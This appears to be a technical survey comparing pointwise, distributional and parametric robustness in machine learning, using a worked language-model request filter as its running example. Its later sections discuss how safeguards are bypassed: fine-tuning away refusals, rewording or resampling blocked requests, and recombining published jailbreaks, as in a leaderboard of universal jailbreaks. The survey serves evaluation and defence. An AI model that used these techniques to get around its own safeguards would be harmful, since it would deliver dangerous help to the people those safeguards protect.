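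*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same objection to the usual definition of tamper resistance. People who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal activations with much less effort than retraining takes, so an attack budget stated only in training steps omits their easiest attacks. The paper tests Qwen3.5-9B and two smaller models with built-in safeguards.

*TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks and tests for comparing defences under the same conditions. It measures the model's usefulness as well as its harmfulness after tampering, because an attack that removes a model's refusals but ruins its abilities is of little use to the attacker.

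### Retraining as a safety test

Developers can also use tampering to test models whose parameters they keep private. Attacks on inputs, such as searches for harmful prompts, give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate of the harmful behavior an unknown prompt could cause.

For 64 of the 65 models tested, the more effective of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. On 60 of the 65, it also did at least as well as an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the research team. Because there were exceptions, fine-tuning doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit on what other attacks can recover. All the models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

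For an open-weight model, the same test measures a direct threat, because users can carry out the attack themselves. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers thoroughly test what their models can do once someone has removed the safeguards.

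## Does robustness to input changes go together with robustness to parameter changes?

In a single linear layer, every change to the input has a matching change to the weights. Suppose the layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W, and the input changes by δ. Then

W(x + δ) = (W + ΔW)x, where ΔW = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖².

The symbol xᵀ means x written as a row, so Wδxᵀ is a matrix of the same shape as W. Multiplying ΔW by x produces the factor xᵀx = ‖x‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves Wδ, the shift that the input change causes. The length of ΔW, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is

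‖ΔW‖ = ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖,

and no shorter weight change produces that shift at x.

In the two-weight example, W is (3, 4) and x is (2, 1). The nearest input on the boundary is (0.8, −0.6), so δ is (−1.2, −1.6). This change has length 2 and lowers the score by 10. The matching weight change is −10 · (2, 1)/5 = (−4, −2), with length 10/√5 ≈ 4.47. It changes the weights to (−1, 2), as in the direct calculation.

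This match gives a guarantee in one direction. Suppose a network begins with a fully connected layer, in which every unit has its own weight for every input coordinate. Suppose also that the prediction at x survives every change to that layer's weights of length up to r. An input change δ has the same effect as a weight change of length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖, so the prediction survives δ as well if that length is at most r. If W stretches vectors by a factor of at most s, the robust radius at x is at least

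r‖x‖/s.

For the two-weight classifier this is 4.47 · √5/5 = 2, the exact radius. For the small ReLU network at (1, 0.5), the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only half the true radius. Each first-layer weight could change by up to 0.333, which moves each hidden sum by up to 0.5. An L∞ input change of 0.25 moves neither sum by more than 0.5, so the radius is at least 0.25. Interval bounds also gave half the true value, for the same reason.

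### Where the match fails

A model can be robust to input changes without being robust to weight changes. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 100 and "dog" a score of 99.99 for every image, and both scores are stored as parameters. Its robust radius is infinite everywhere, but lowering the "cat" score by slightly more than 0.01 per cent changes every prediction. The later layers of any network can have a milder form of this problem, because the earlier layers may remove an input change before it reaches them, while a change to their own weights affects them directly.

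A weight change also acts on all inputs. The ΔW that matches δ at x shifts the output at another input x′ by Wδ · (x·x′)/‖x‖². The change that lowers the score by 10 at (2, 1) therefore lowers it by 100 at (20, 10) and has no effect at (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to (2, 1).

Adversarial training can use a separate δ for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A unit in a fully connected first layer has only 3,072 weights, so one weight change can't in general reproduce all those shifts. A convolutional layer has even fewer weights because it uses the same ones at every position, and the matching ΔW usually breaks this weight sharing. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the convolutional networks used in most experiments on this question. Rescaling a network's layers also alters how large a weight change it tolerates, without changing its robust radii.

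### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Whether the two kinds of robustness go together in trained networks is therefore mostly a matter for experiment. One way to test it is to train a network against weight changes alone and then attack its inputs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and co-workers introduced in 2020, looks for

min over θ of max L(θ + Δθ), with Δθ ranging over all changes with ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ρ,

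where L is the average loss on unaltered inputs. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at θ for a batch of examples.
2. Move the parameters to θ + ρg/‖g‖, the point at distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point, return to θ, and use the new gradient to update it.

Suppose a model with one weight has two minima. At a distance t from the minimum, the loss is 50t² for the first and 0.1 + t² for the second. The ordinary training objective is lower at the first minimum, where the loss is zero. The highest loss within a distance ρ = 0.1 is 0.5 for the first minimum and 0.11 for the second, so the SAM objective is lower at the second.

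Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, compared SAM with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with ten gradient steps per image.

| Training method | Unaltered images (%) | L∞ budget 1/255 (%) | L∞ budget 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 |
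| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

SAM improved accuracy under attack without lowering ordinary accuracy. It needs only one extra gradient computation per step, compared with ten for the adversarial training in the table. Wei and colleagues suggest it as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when ordinary accuracy must not fall. But adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 lost only 0.9 points of ordinary accuracy, and its accuracy under attack was higher than SAM's by 30 points at 1/255 and 60 points at 2/255. Even 2/255 is only a quarter of the budget used for RobustBench's main list.

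Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, extended the tests to more data and attacks. They highlight a rise in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 3.4 to 25.4 per cent, with an L₂ budget of 32/255. The lower figure comes from a network trained with the Adam optimiser, but stochastic gradient descent, the other standard choice, already gave 11.4 per cent. The size of the gain on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, because the paper gives 47.8 per cent for SAM with ρ = 0.3 in the main results and 57.8 per cent in a comparison of SAM's variants.

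The improvement also appears in text. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to classify film reviews, SAM lowered the success rate of one word-changing attack from 22.7 to 17.1 per cent and that of another from 84.1 to 74.5 per cent.

Both papers explain the effect with a linear classifier that has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature agrees with the label with probability p, and an attacker can't change it. Each weak feature is noisy, with an average of only η times the label, so a small attack can cancel it. If each weak feature has a weight of 1, ordinary training gives the strong feature the weight

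w* = ln(p/(1 − p))/(2η).

Adversarial training with a budget ε replaces η with η − ε, so setting ε = η/2 doubles the weight. According to the papers, SAM increases the weight by a fraction of about ⅔ε², where ε now denotes the allowed change in the weight itself.

Wei and colleagues' proof contains an error at this step. The slope of the accuracy curve contains the factor exp(−w²/2d), but the proof uses exp(−w²), which omits the number of weak features, d. With the correct factor, SAM raises the weight by a share of ε²/(3d), which is 0.03 per cent for ε = 0.3 and d = 100, not 6 per cent. The direction of the effect is still right, but the model can't explain gains as large as the measured ones.

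### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial training has a weakness that training against weight changes might reduce. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 84 per cent of its training images but only 43 per cent of test images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, report this gap and try to narrow it by changing inputs and weights together. For each batch, their method:

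1. alters every image separately, in ten gradient steps, to raise its loss;
2. makes one shared change to the weights that raises the average loss on the altered images, limited in each layer to a share γ of the length of that layer's weights;
3. computes the gradient with the altered images and weights, then removes the weight change and updates the original weights.

The extra work lengthens training by about 8 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.6 to 54.0 per cent for standard adversarial training and from 53.1 to 56.2 per cent for TRADES.

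Much of the benefit of weight perturbation comes from preventing overfitting. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of standard adversarial training under a weaker attack peaked at 27.2 per cent and fell to 20.8 by the end of training. With weight perturbation, it peaked at 30.7 and ended at 30.3. Stopping the standard method at its peak would close most of the gap in final accuracy. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) also attributes the gain mainly to reduced overfitting.

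The direction of the weight change matters a great deal. A random change had to be about as long as the weights themselves to flatten the loss as much as a worst-case change of 0.5 per cent did, and at that size it made the network hard to train. A worst-case change can also do harm if it is too large. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a γ of 2 per cent gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test images, but lower accuracy under attack on both. Yu and colleagues saw the same decline and suggest that a network has limited capacity, so resisting large weight changes leaves less for resisting input changes.

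### Are robust networks flatter?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, took networks trained against input attacks in many different ways and measured how well they tolerated weight changes. For the average-case measure, they moved each layer's weights randomly by up to half the length of the layer's weight vector, attacked the inputs again, and recorded how far the loss under attack rose. For the worst-case measure, they moved the weights in a harmful direction, with a much smaller limit. A low value on either measure means the loss is flat, and rescaling the layers doesn't affect the measures because both limits are relative to the size of each layer's weights.

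| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack, end of training (%) | Accuracy under attack, stopped early (%) | Average rise in loss | Worst-case rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With extra unlabelled images | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat regions | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
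| With SiLU units instead of ReLU | 40.0 | 46.3 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Standard | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

The two rises in loss are for the networks at the end of training. Across all the networks, the loss under attack had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case measure but only 0.54 with the worst-case measure.

Overfitting also explains much of this pattern. Stutz and colleagues sorted the training methods into three groups by their final robustness, and the groups averaged 45.7, 41.3 and 39.0 per cent accuracy under attack. With early stopping, which also led to flatter regions, the same groups averaged 46.4, 44.0 and 45.6 per cent, so the group that had been least robust overtook the middle one.

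Their result is also specific to the flatness of the loss under attack. They don't expect the flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with adversarial robustness, so a network that tolerates memory faults on normal images may still be easy to fool with altered ones.

### Does flatness help under distribution shift?

A model in a flat region should lose little under a data shift if the shift's main effect is to displace the loss surface slightly. The common argument that flat models are robust to data shifts relies on this condition, but a shift can also raise the surface. Suppose new data move the minimum by 0.1 for both a flat model with curvature 2 and a sharp model with curvature 8. This displacement adds 0.01 to the flat model's loss and 0.04 to the sharp model's. If the new data also raise the whole surface by 0.3 for the flat model and 0.1 for the sharp one, the flat model's loss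 increases more, by 0.31 compared with 0.14.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested the argument on large networks. They limited each weight's change relative to its size, so rescaling can't explain their result. To find the worst change, they adapted Auto-PGD, an attack designed for inputs, to weights. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative on the original test images and shifted versions. A negative correlation means sharper networks tended to make fewer errors. Sharpness correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and these can help or hurt generalization depending on the task.

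These results count against using flatness as a general sign of robustness to shifts. They are compatible with the results of Stutz and colleagues, who measured the loss under attack and compared robustness to attacks.

Training with SAM gave mixed results on corrupted images in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. On a sample of CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 34.9 per cent with ordinary training, 32.6 per cent with SAM and 36.7 per cent with an adaptive version of SAM. Adversarial training gave 15.7 or 23.1 per cent, depending on the norm. All these figures are surprisingly low. Zhang and colleagues used only the middle level of corruption, yet an ordinarily trained network tested by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues kept 68.4 per cent accuracy even at the most severe level. This disagreement makes it risky to rely on the absolute figures or on small differences between them.

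In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) compared two transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. One was trained with an added penalty for changing its output when the particles' motion was measured in a different reference frame. The largest eigenvalue of this model's Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, was 0.079 times the other model's. Adding noise to the particles' momentum also harmed this model less. Glowacki interprets these results as support for a link between a small largest eigenvalue and robustness to both parameter and input changes.

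The comparison can't separate the effect of curvature from that of the penalty, which directly trains the model to ignore certain input changes. The curvature and noise tests also used only one model of each kind. Stutz and colleagues rescaled one network, which changed its largest eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting its robustness. Across their networks, the largest eigenvalue didn't correlate with adversarial robustness.

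Glowacki also replaced one of the two particle types in the test data with a type the models hadn't trained on, and averaged accuracy over three models of each kind. With a similar particle, the penalised models averaged 78.4 per cent and the others 76.6, a difference smaller than the variation among the three penalised models. With a very different particle, the averages were 54.1 and 52.6 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent if both types are equally common.

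### Changing the input and the weights together

A model's inputs and parameters can both change at once, for example when a chip with faulty memory processes altered images. Separate certificates for input and weight changes don't cover this case. At the input (2, 1), the two-weight classifier withstands any input change shorter than 2 and any weight change shorter than 4.47. Moving only the input to (2, 0), a change of length 1, leaves a positive score of 6. Moving only the weights to (0, 4), a change of length 3, leaves a positive score of 4. But both changes together give a score of 0 · 2 + 4 · 0 = 0.

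A joint certificate has to divide the margin between the two changes. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) proves a theorem of this kind for networks whose scores change at a limited rate near each input. If the input can change by up to ν, the prediction at a training input also survives parameter changes of up to

(margin − aν)/(2b),

where a and b limit how fast the scores change with the input and with the parameters. Both changes must also be small enough for these limits to apply.

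Such bounds can be loose because they assume that the worst effects all occur together. For the two-weight classifier, a similar calculation shows that the score is at least 10 − 5‖δ‖ − (√5 + ‖δ‖)‖ΔW‖. With an input change of length 1, this bound certifies weight changes up to 1.55, about half the true limit of 3. An exact calculation is easy with two weights, but Wurm's hardness result applies to larger networks once the weights can vary.

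Adversarial weight perturbation trains models against simultaneous changes to inputs and weights, but it was evaluated using attacks on inputs, with the weights left as trained. The results therefore don't show how much it protects against changes to both at once.

### Changing the distribution behind one prediction

Some classifiers' parameters encode a probability distribution, so a single notion of robustness can combine the pointwise, distributional and parametric senses. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) fix a single input and ask how far the learned distribution can change before the prediction for that input changes. The target is one prediction, as in pointwise robustness, but the modifier is the distribution encoded by the model's parameters.

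A naive Bayes classifier, for example, stores how common each class is and how often each feature occurs within a class. Suppose it has learned that flu and colds are equally common, and that 80 per cent of flu patients and 20 per cent of cold patients have a fever. For a patient with a fever, it compares 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4 with 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1 and predicts flu. Now let every learned probability be wrong by up to δ. In the worst case, the comparison is between

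(0.5 − δ)(0.8 − δ) and (0.5 + δ)(0.2 + δ).

The two are equal at δ = 0.15, so that is the prediction's robustness value. Unlike in distributional robustness, the classifier changes along with the distribution, and the patient stays the same.

Detavernier and De Bock used the value to decide which predictions to trust. On 11 data sets, they discarded the predictions with the lowest values and measured accuracy on the rest. For naive Bayes, under one measure of changes to the distribution, average accuracy was 82.2 per cent after they discarded a tenth of the predictions and 93.1 per cent after they discarded nine tenths.

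For generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one distribution, they varied the weights on the trees' branches instead of the stored probabilities. With another measure of change, the corresponding accuracies were 84.0 and 90.5 per cent. The best of six standard uncertainty measures did slightly better at both points, with 84.1 and 91.7 per cent. However, a different measure was best at each point, and both require retraining the model on resampled data, while the robustness value needs only the existing model.

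## How does the choice among the three senses change what a defence must achieve?

A defence that works against one kind of change may do nothing against another. The table compares what a defence must achieve under each sense and what the people testing it must do.

| | Pointwise | Distributional | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | Noise, or someone who alters an input | A new population, new equipment, or an attacker with one budget for all inputs | Rounding, faulty memory, or someone with access to the weights |
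| What changes | One input | The distribution of inputs | The model's stored numbers |
| Choice of the change | Separately for each input | Once for the whole population, though some inputs may move farther than others | Once, for every input that follows |
| Failure | The prediction at that input changes | The expected loss exceeds a limit | The expected loss exceeds a limit, or a protected prediction changes |
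| Sufficient evidence | A certificate for that input | A bound over the ambiguity set, and a reason to believe that future inputs fall within it | A bound over the allowed weight changes (for retraining, failed attacks within the budget give weaker evidence) |
| What a pass leaves open | Whether the prediction is right, and whether other inputs are safe | Whether any particular input is safe | Whether the unchanged model behaves well on altered or unfamiliar inputs |

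### A filter for harmful requests

Suppose a company runs a language model behind a filter, a classifier that reads each request and either blocks it or passes it to the model. The system fails if it gives useful help with a harmful request. If users send ten million requests a day, one request in a thousand is harmful, and the system fails on one harmful request in a thousand, then it fails on one request in a million, or ten times a day on average. If failures are independent, the probability of a day without a failure is e⁻¹⁰, so the company can expect such a day about once in 60 years.

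The figure of ten depends on who sends the requests. Suppose 1 per cent of harmful requests are in one language, and the system fails on 5 per cent of these and on one in 2,000 of the rest. The overall failure rate is still about one in a thousand. If the company then launches in a new country and that language's share rises to 20 per cent, the system fails 104 times a day, although the filter has not changed. A distributional defence would make the filter better at that language. Cutting the failure rate there to 0.5 per cent would reduce the daily total to 14.

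An adversary who wants one particular answer does not care about the average failure rate and can reword a blocked request until some version gets through. If each of 1,000 rewordings has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. The adversary can also publish the successful wording. Once other people send it deliberately, its rarity in ordinary traffic no longer limits how often the system fails. A pointwise defence has to block every rewording in some stated set. The company can also limit the number of attempts, without changing the filter, by closing accounts that send many blocked requests.

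A changed weight file can affect every request. If a faulty update makes the filter pass everything, all 10,000 harmful requests a day reach the model, and only the model's own refusals can stop them. The company doesn't have to prove that the filter tolerates such changes, because it can check the file before loading it. It computes the file's cryptographic hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does, and compares it with the recorded value. This check misses memory faults that occur after loading and harmful updates that the company itself approved. It also doesn't protect an open-weight model, which users run themselves.

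### What a clean test shows

The company can't observe its true failure rate p directly. If it runs n independent tests, the probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is about −3. After a clean test, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, the same limit as for random points in a ball.

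If a model handles 10,000 ordinary test requests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day at 10 million requests a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million at the same confidence level takes three million requests without a failure. A single failure among them raises the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

Testing only harmful requests takes far less work. If 3,000 of them produce no failure, the system fails on less than one harmful request in a thousand. Multiplying that rate by the share of requests that are harmful, one in a thousand, gives the same limit of one in a million. But the company has to know that share, and its 3,000 test requests have to resemble the harmful requests people send.

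The bound applies only to the distribution that the tests came from, and it assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 requests are variations on 100 templates, and all variations of a template tend to succeed or fail together, they provide little more information than 100 independent requests, and the bound is close to 3 per cent.

Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. Researchers usually leave this to a judge, which may be another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what the judge's mistakes do to the result. Let a be the true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge detects, and u the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported rate is

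ta + u(1 − a).

In one example, two systems each fail on half of the attacks, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers. But the reported failure rates are 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems.

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it raises about a thousand false alarms for every real failure. A judge that misses failures also weakens the 3/n bound. If it detects only 80 per cent of them, a test with no detected failures gives a bound of 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n.

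### Asking again

Most language models choose each word partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. If every answer fails independently with probability p, at least one of K answers fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 98 per cent after 392. The figure of 392 comes from a paper whose comparison of two attack methods Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. The paper generated 392 answers per request for its own method and judged the most promising one, but judged only a single answer for the rival method. On Llama 2, now an old model, the success rates were 89 per cent for the paper's own method and 31 per cent for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical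 treatment with three-year survival under another.

The average failure rate on single answers doesn't determine how often a system fails when requests are repeated. Suppose two systems both fail on 1 per cent of single answers. In system A, every harmful request has a 1 per cent chance of success each time. In system B, one harmful request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do. After 100 attempts at each request, 63 per cent of requests have succeeded at least once against A, but still only 1 per cent against B. An attacker who wants an answer to a particular question would therefore prefer to face A, while one who needs a prompt that works every time would prefer B.

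*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports such an increase for unaltered harmful requests. Few succeeded with one answer, but reported success rates were much higher with 100 answers per request, at an ordinary setting for randomness. The size of the increase depended on how success was judged. A test for standard refusal phrases counted every request as a success, because each had at least one answer without such a phrase. Manual inspection put the rate at about 42 per cent of 50 requests, since an answer can be incoherent without being a refusal. The paper argues that a safety guarantee should state the cumulative probability of failure over repeated attempts. For the filter, such a guarantee might limit what one determined user can obtain in a day.

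*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes many people making different requests from one person repeating the same request. In its model of mixed traffic, a share h of requests is harmful, and a harmful request succeeds with average probability θ. If the harmful requests are drawn independently, the chance of at least one failure in N requests is 1 − (1 − hθ)ᴺ. In the filter example, h and θ are both one in a thousand, so the chance of at least one failure in a day is 99.995 per cent.

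If instead somebody repeats one request, the chance of at least one success rises more slowly, because that request may be a hard one. The paper describes how the success probability varies between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.1 and 9.9, for example, the average success probability is 1 per cent, but most requests lie well below it. The chance of at least one success is then 22 per cent after 100 attempts at a single randomly chosen request, and 50 per cent after 10,000 attempts. With 100 different requests, each tried once, it would be 63 per cent.

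### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A company can rarely test a model on as many requests as it will later receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the results of a small test to predict failures that the test missed. They measure each request's elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly generated answer shows the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording whether the request failed. A request that the model refuses every time in a test may still have a p of one in a million. In most of their experiments, they calculate the probability of a specific harmful sentence from the model's output probabilities, so they don't have to generate millions of answers.

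The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each probability to the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a request is.
3. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

The line implies that −ln p for the worst of n requests shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that factor is ¾ and −ln p is 16 for the worst of 100 requests.

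| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst one | Chance that an answer to it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

In this example, a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly produce no failures, but its results would indicate that the larger set contains a request that fails once in 850 attempts.

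Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 per cent were. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give the developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

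They also forecast the chance that at least one answer fails when each request gets one answer, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if no single pᵢ is. Forecasts made from 1,000 test requests were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. They are too imprecise to distinguish ten failures a day from one, but they can distinguish a system that will fail within a week from one that should last for years.

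Jones and colleagues made forecasts for sets of requests up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. The models date from 2024. More importantly for the choice of sense, they drew the test requests and the later ones from the same distribution, and they left out adversaries who adapt to the model's answers. Their forecasts therefore apply to the filter's ordinary traffic, as long as the mix of requests stays the same.

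A developer could search for failing requests instead. Jones and colleagues object that a search can find failures too rare to occur in use and can miss failures that do occur. The first objection matters if the developer wants to know how many failures ordinary users will cause. It is much weaker if the developer is defending against an adversary, because a request that ordinary users would never send is still dangerous if the adversary can find it.

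### How well deployed safeguards resist attack

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, published such a search in July 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and built software to combine them. It then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological or cyber attacks.

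| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one with basic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

By the 3/n rule, the zeros in the second column mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 0.3 per cent of the attacks the software would assemble at random are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, and the same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a limit is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve. On Gemini, only 1.8 per cent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46 per cent of the expert-guided ones. The rule gives no limit for the expert-guided attacks on the two stronger models, because the experts didn't choose them at random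 and other experts might choose differently.

The definition of success, a universal jailbreak, also excludes attacks that work on 70 per cent of the requests in an area and attacks that extract a single dangerous answer. The announcement's subheading says that the two stronger models "did not fail once", but the test shows only that no attack passed the 75 per cent mark. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) more carefully describes the result as "not a certificate of safety" and explains that the testers deliberately left out some attacks.

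The resources an attacker needs are a useful measure for this threat because they give the attacker's budget directly, as the burglary ratings of safes do. But this measure covers only the search for a jailbreak. Once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, the next user needs almost no resources until the developer blocks it. Attackers can also choose the weakest model, so a company's strong safeguards protect its own system but don't necessarily make the dangerous help harder to get.

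Government testers have seen large improvements too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. FAR.AI's zeros are consistent with this because the two organisations tested different models and FAR.AI mainly recombined known techniques.

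These figures are for attacks through prompts. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, reports much less progress against attackers who can change the weights.

### Training for the wrong budget

A pointwise defence has to assume some budget for the attacker, and a wrong assumption substantially reduces accuracy. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained image classifiers for one L∞ budget and attacked them at others. They also built a conditional network, which receives the budget as an extra input and is trained on randomly varied budgets. An added module, which increases the number of parameters by 4.6 per cent, uses the budget to rescale and shift the network's internal features. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 20 gradient steps.

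| Training | No attack (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95.09 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Budget 2/255 | 91.11 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| Budget 8/255 | 84.07 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| Random budgets, ordinary network | 87.59 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 |
| Conditional network, given the true budget | 93.85 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
| Conditional network, always given 8/255 | 87.44 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |

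Training a network for an attack budget of 8/255 lowers its accuracy by 11 points when there is no attack. A network trained for 2/255 but attacked at 8/255 is 14 points less accurate than one trained for 8/255.

The conditional network avoids most of this loss if it is given the true budget, but an attacker won't reveal that budget. Always setting the input to 8/255 is cautious, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 6.4 points. If the operator sets it to zero and attacks then come at 8/255, accuracy is 11.68 per cent. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the method needs the threat level as an input and leave the case of an unknown level to later work. The conditioning is also imperfect, since the network does better against attacks at 4/255 when the input is set to 8/255 than when it is set correctly.

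Hou and Liu claim that their network matches or beats a set of specialised ones. This mostly holds on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet the larger of their two networks reached only 21.8 per cent at 8/255, against 39.6 per cent for the specialist.

For text, researchers trained a classifier of news articles and let an attacker replace words, but limited how far each replacement could depart from the original. Training for the loosest limit lowered ordinary accuracy by just 1.1 points, from 94.2 to 93.1 per cent. Yet under attacks at that limit, it raised accuracy only from 7.9 to 23.3 per cent. A company that trained its request filter this way might therefore lose little accuracy in ordinary use but gain too little protection to stop a determined adversary.

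The best image classifier depends on whether the attack budget is random or chosen by an adversary. Suppose a share q of images is attacked at 8/255 and the rest are unaltered. The network trained without attacks is more accurate overall than the one trained for 8/255 as long as q is below about 20 per cent. If attacks are that rare and all errors are equally harmful, an operator who maximises average accuracy would choose no defence. An adversary who picks which images to attack can then make the classifier wrong on every image they attack.

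### What standards and the law ask for

Official texts name several of these threats but mostly do not specify budgets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev et al., 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks and countermeasures and supplies a vocabulary for them, but sets no threshold that a defence must meet. It includes attackers who alter inputs or prompts, poison training data, or control a model's parameters, so it covers deliberate changes in both the pointwise and the parametric sense. It does not cover changes such as new cameras or a new patient population, because nobody chooses those in order to cause harm.

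ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to choose and use formal methods, such as proofs that an output stays stable over a stated region of inputs. This kind of stability is closest to pointwise robustness, though the user still has to decide which region matters.

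Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is broader and requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system or its environment, which can include a memory fault as well as a shift in the inputs. A separate paragraph deals with deliberate attacks and lists adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The article touches on all three senses without naming them. It specifies no radius, ambiguity set or failure rate, and the Act relies on technical standards for much of the detail.

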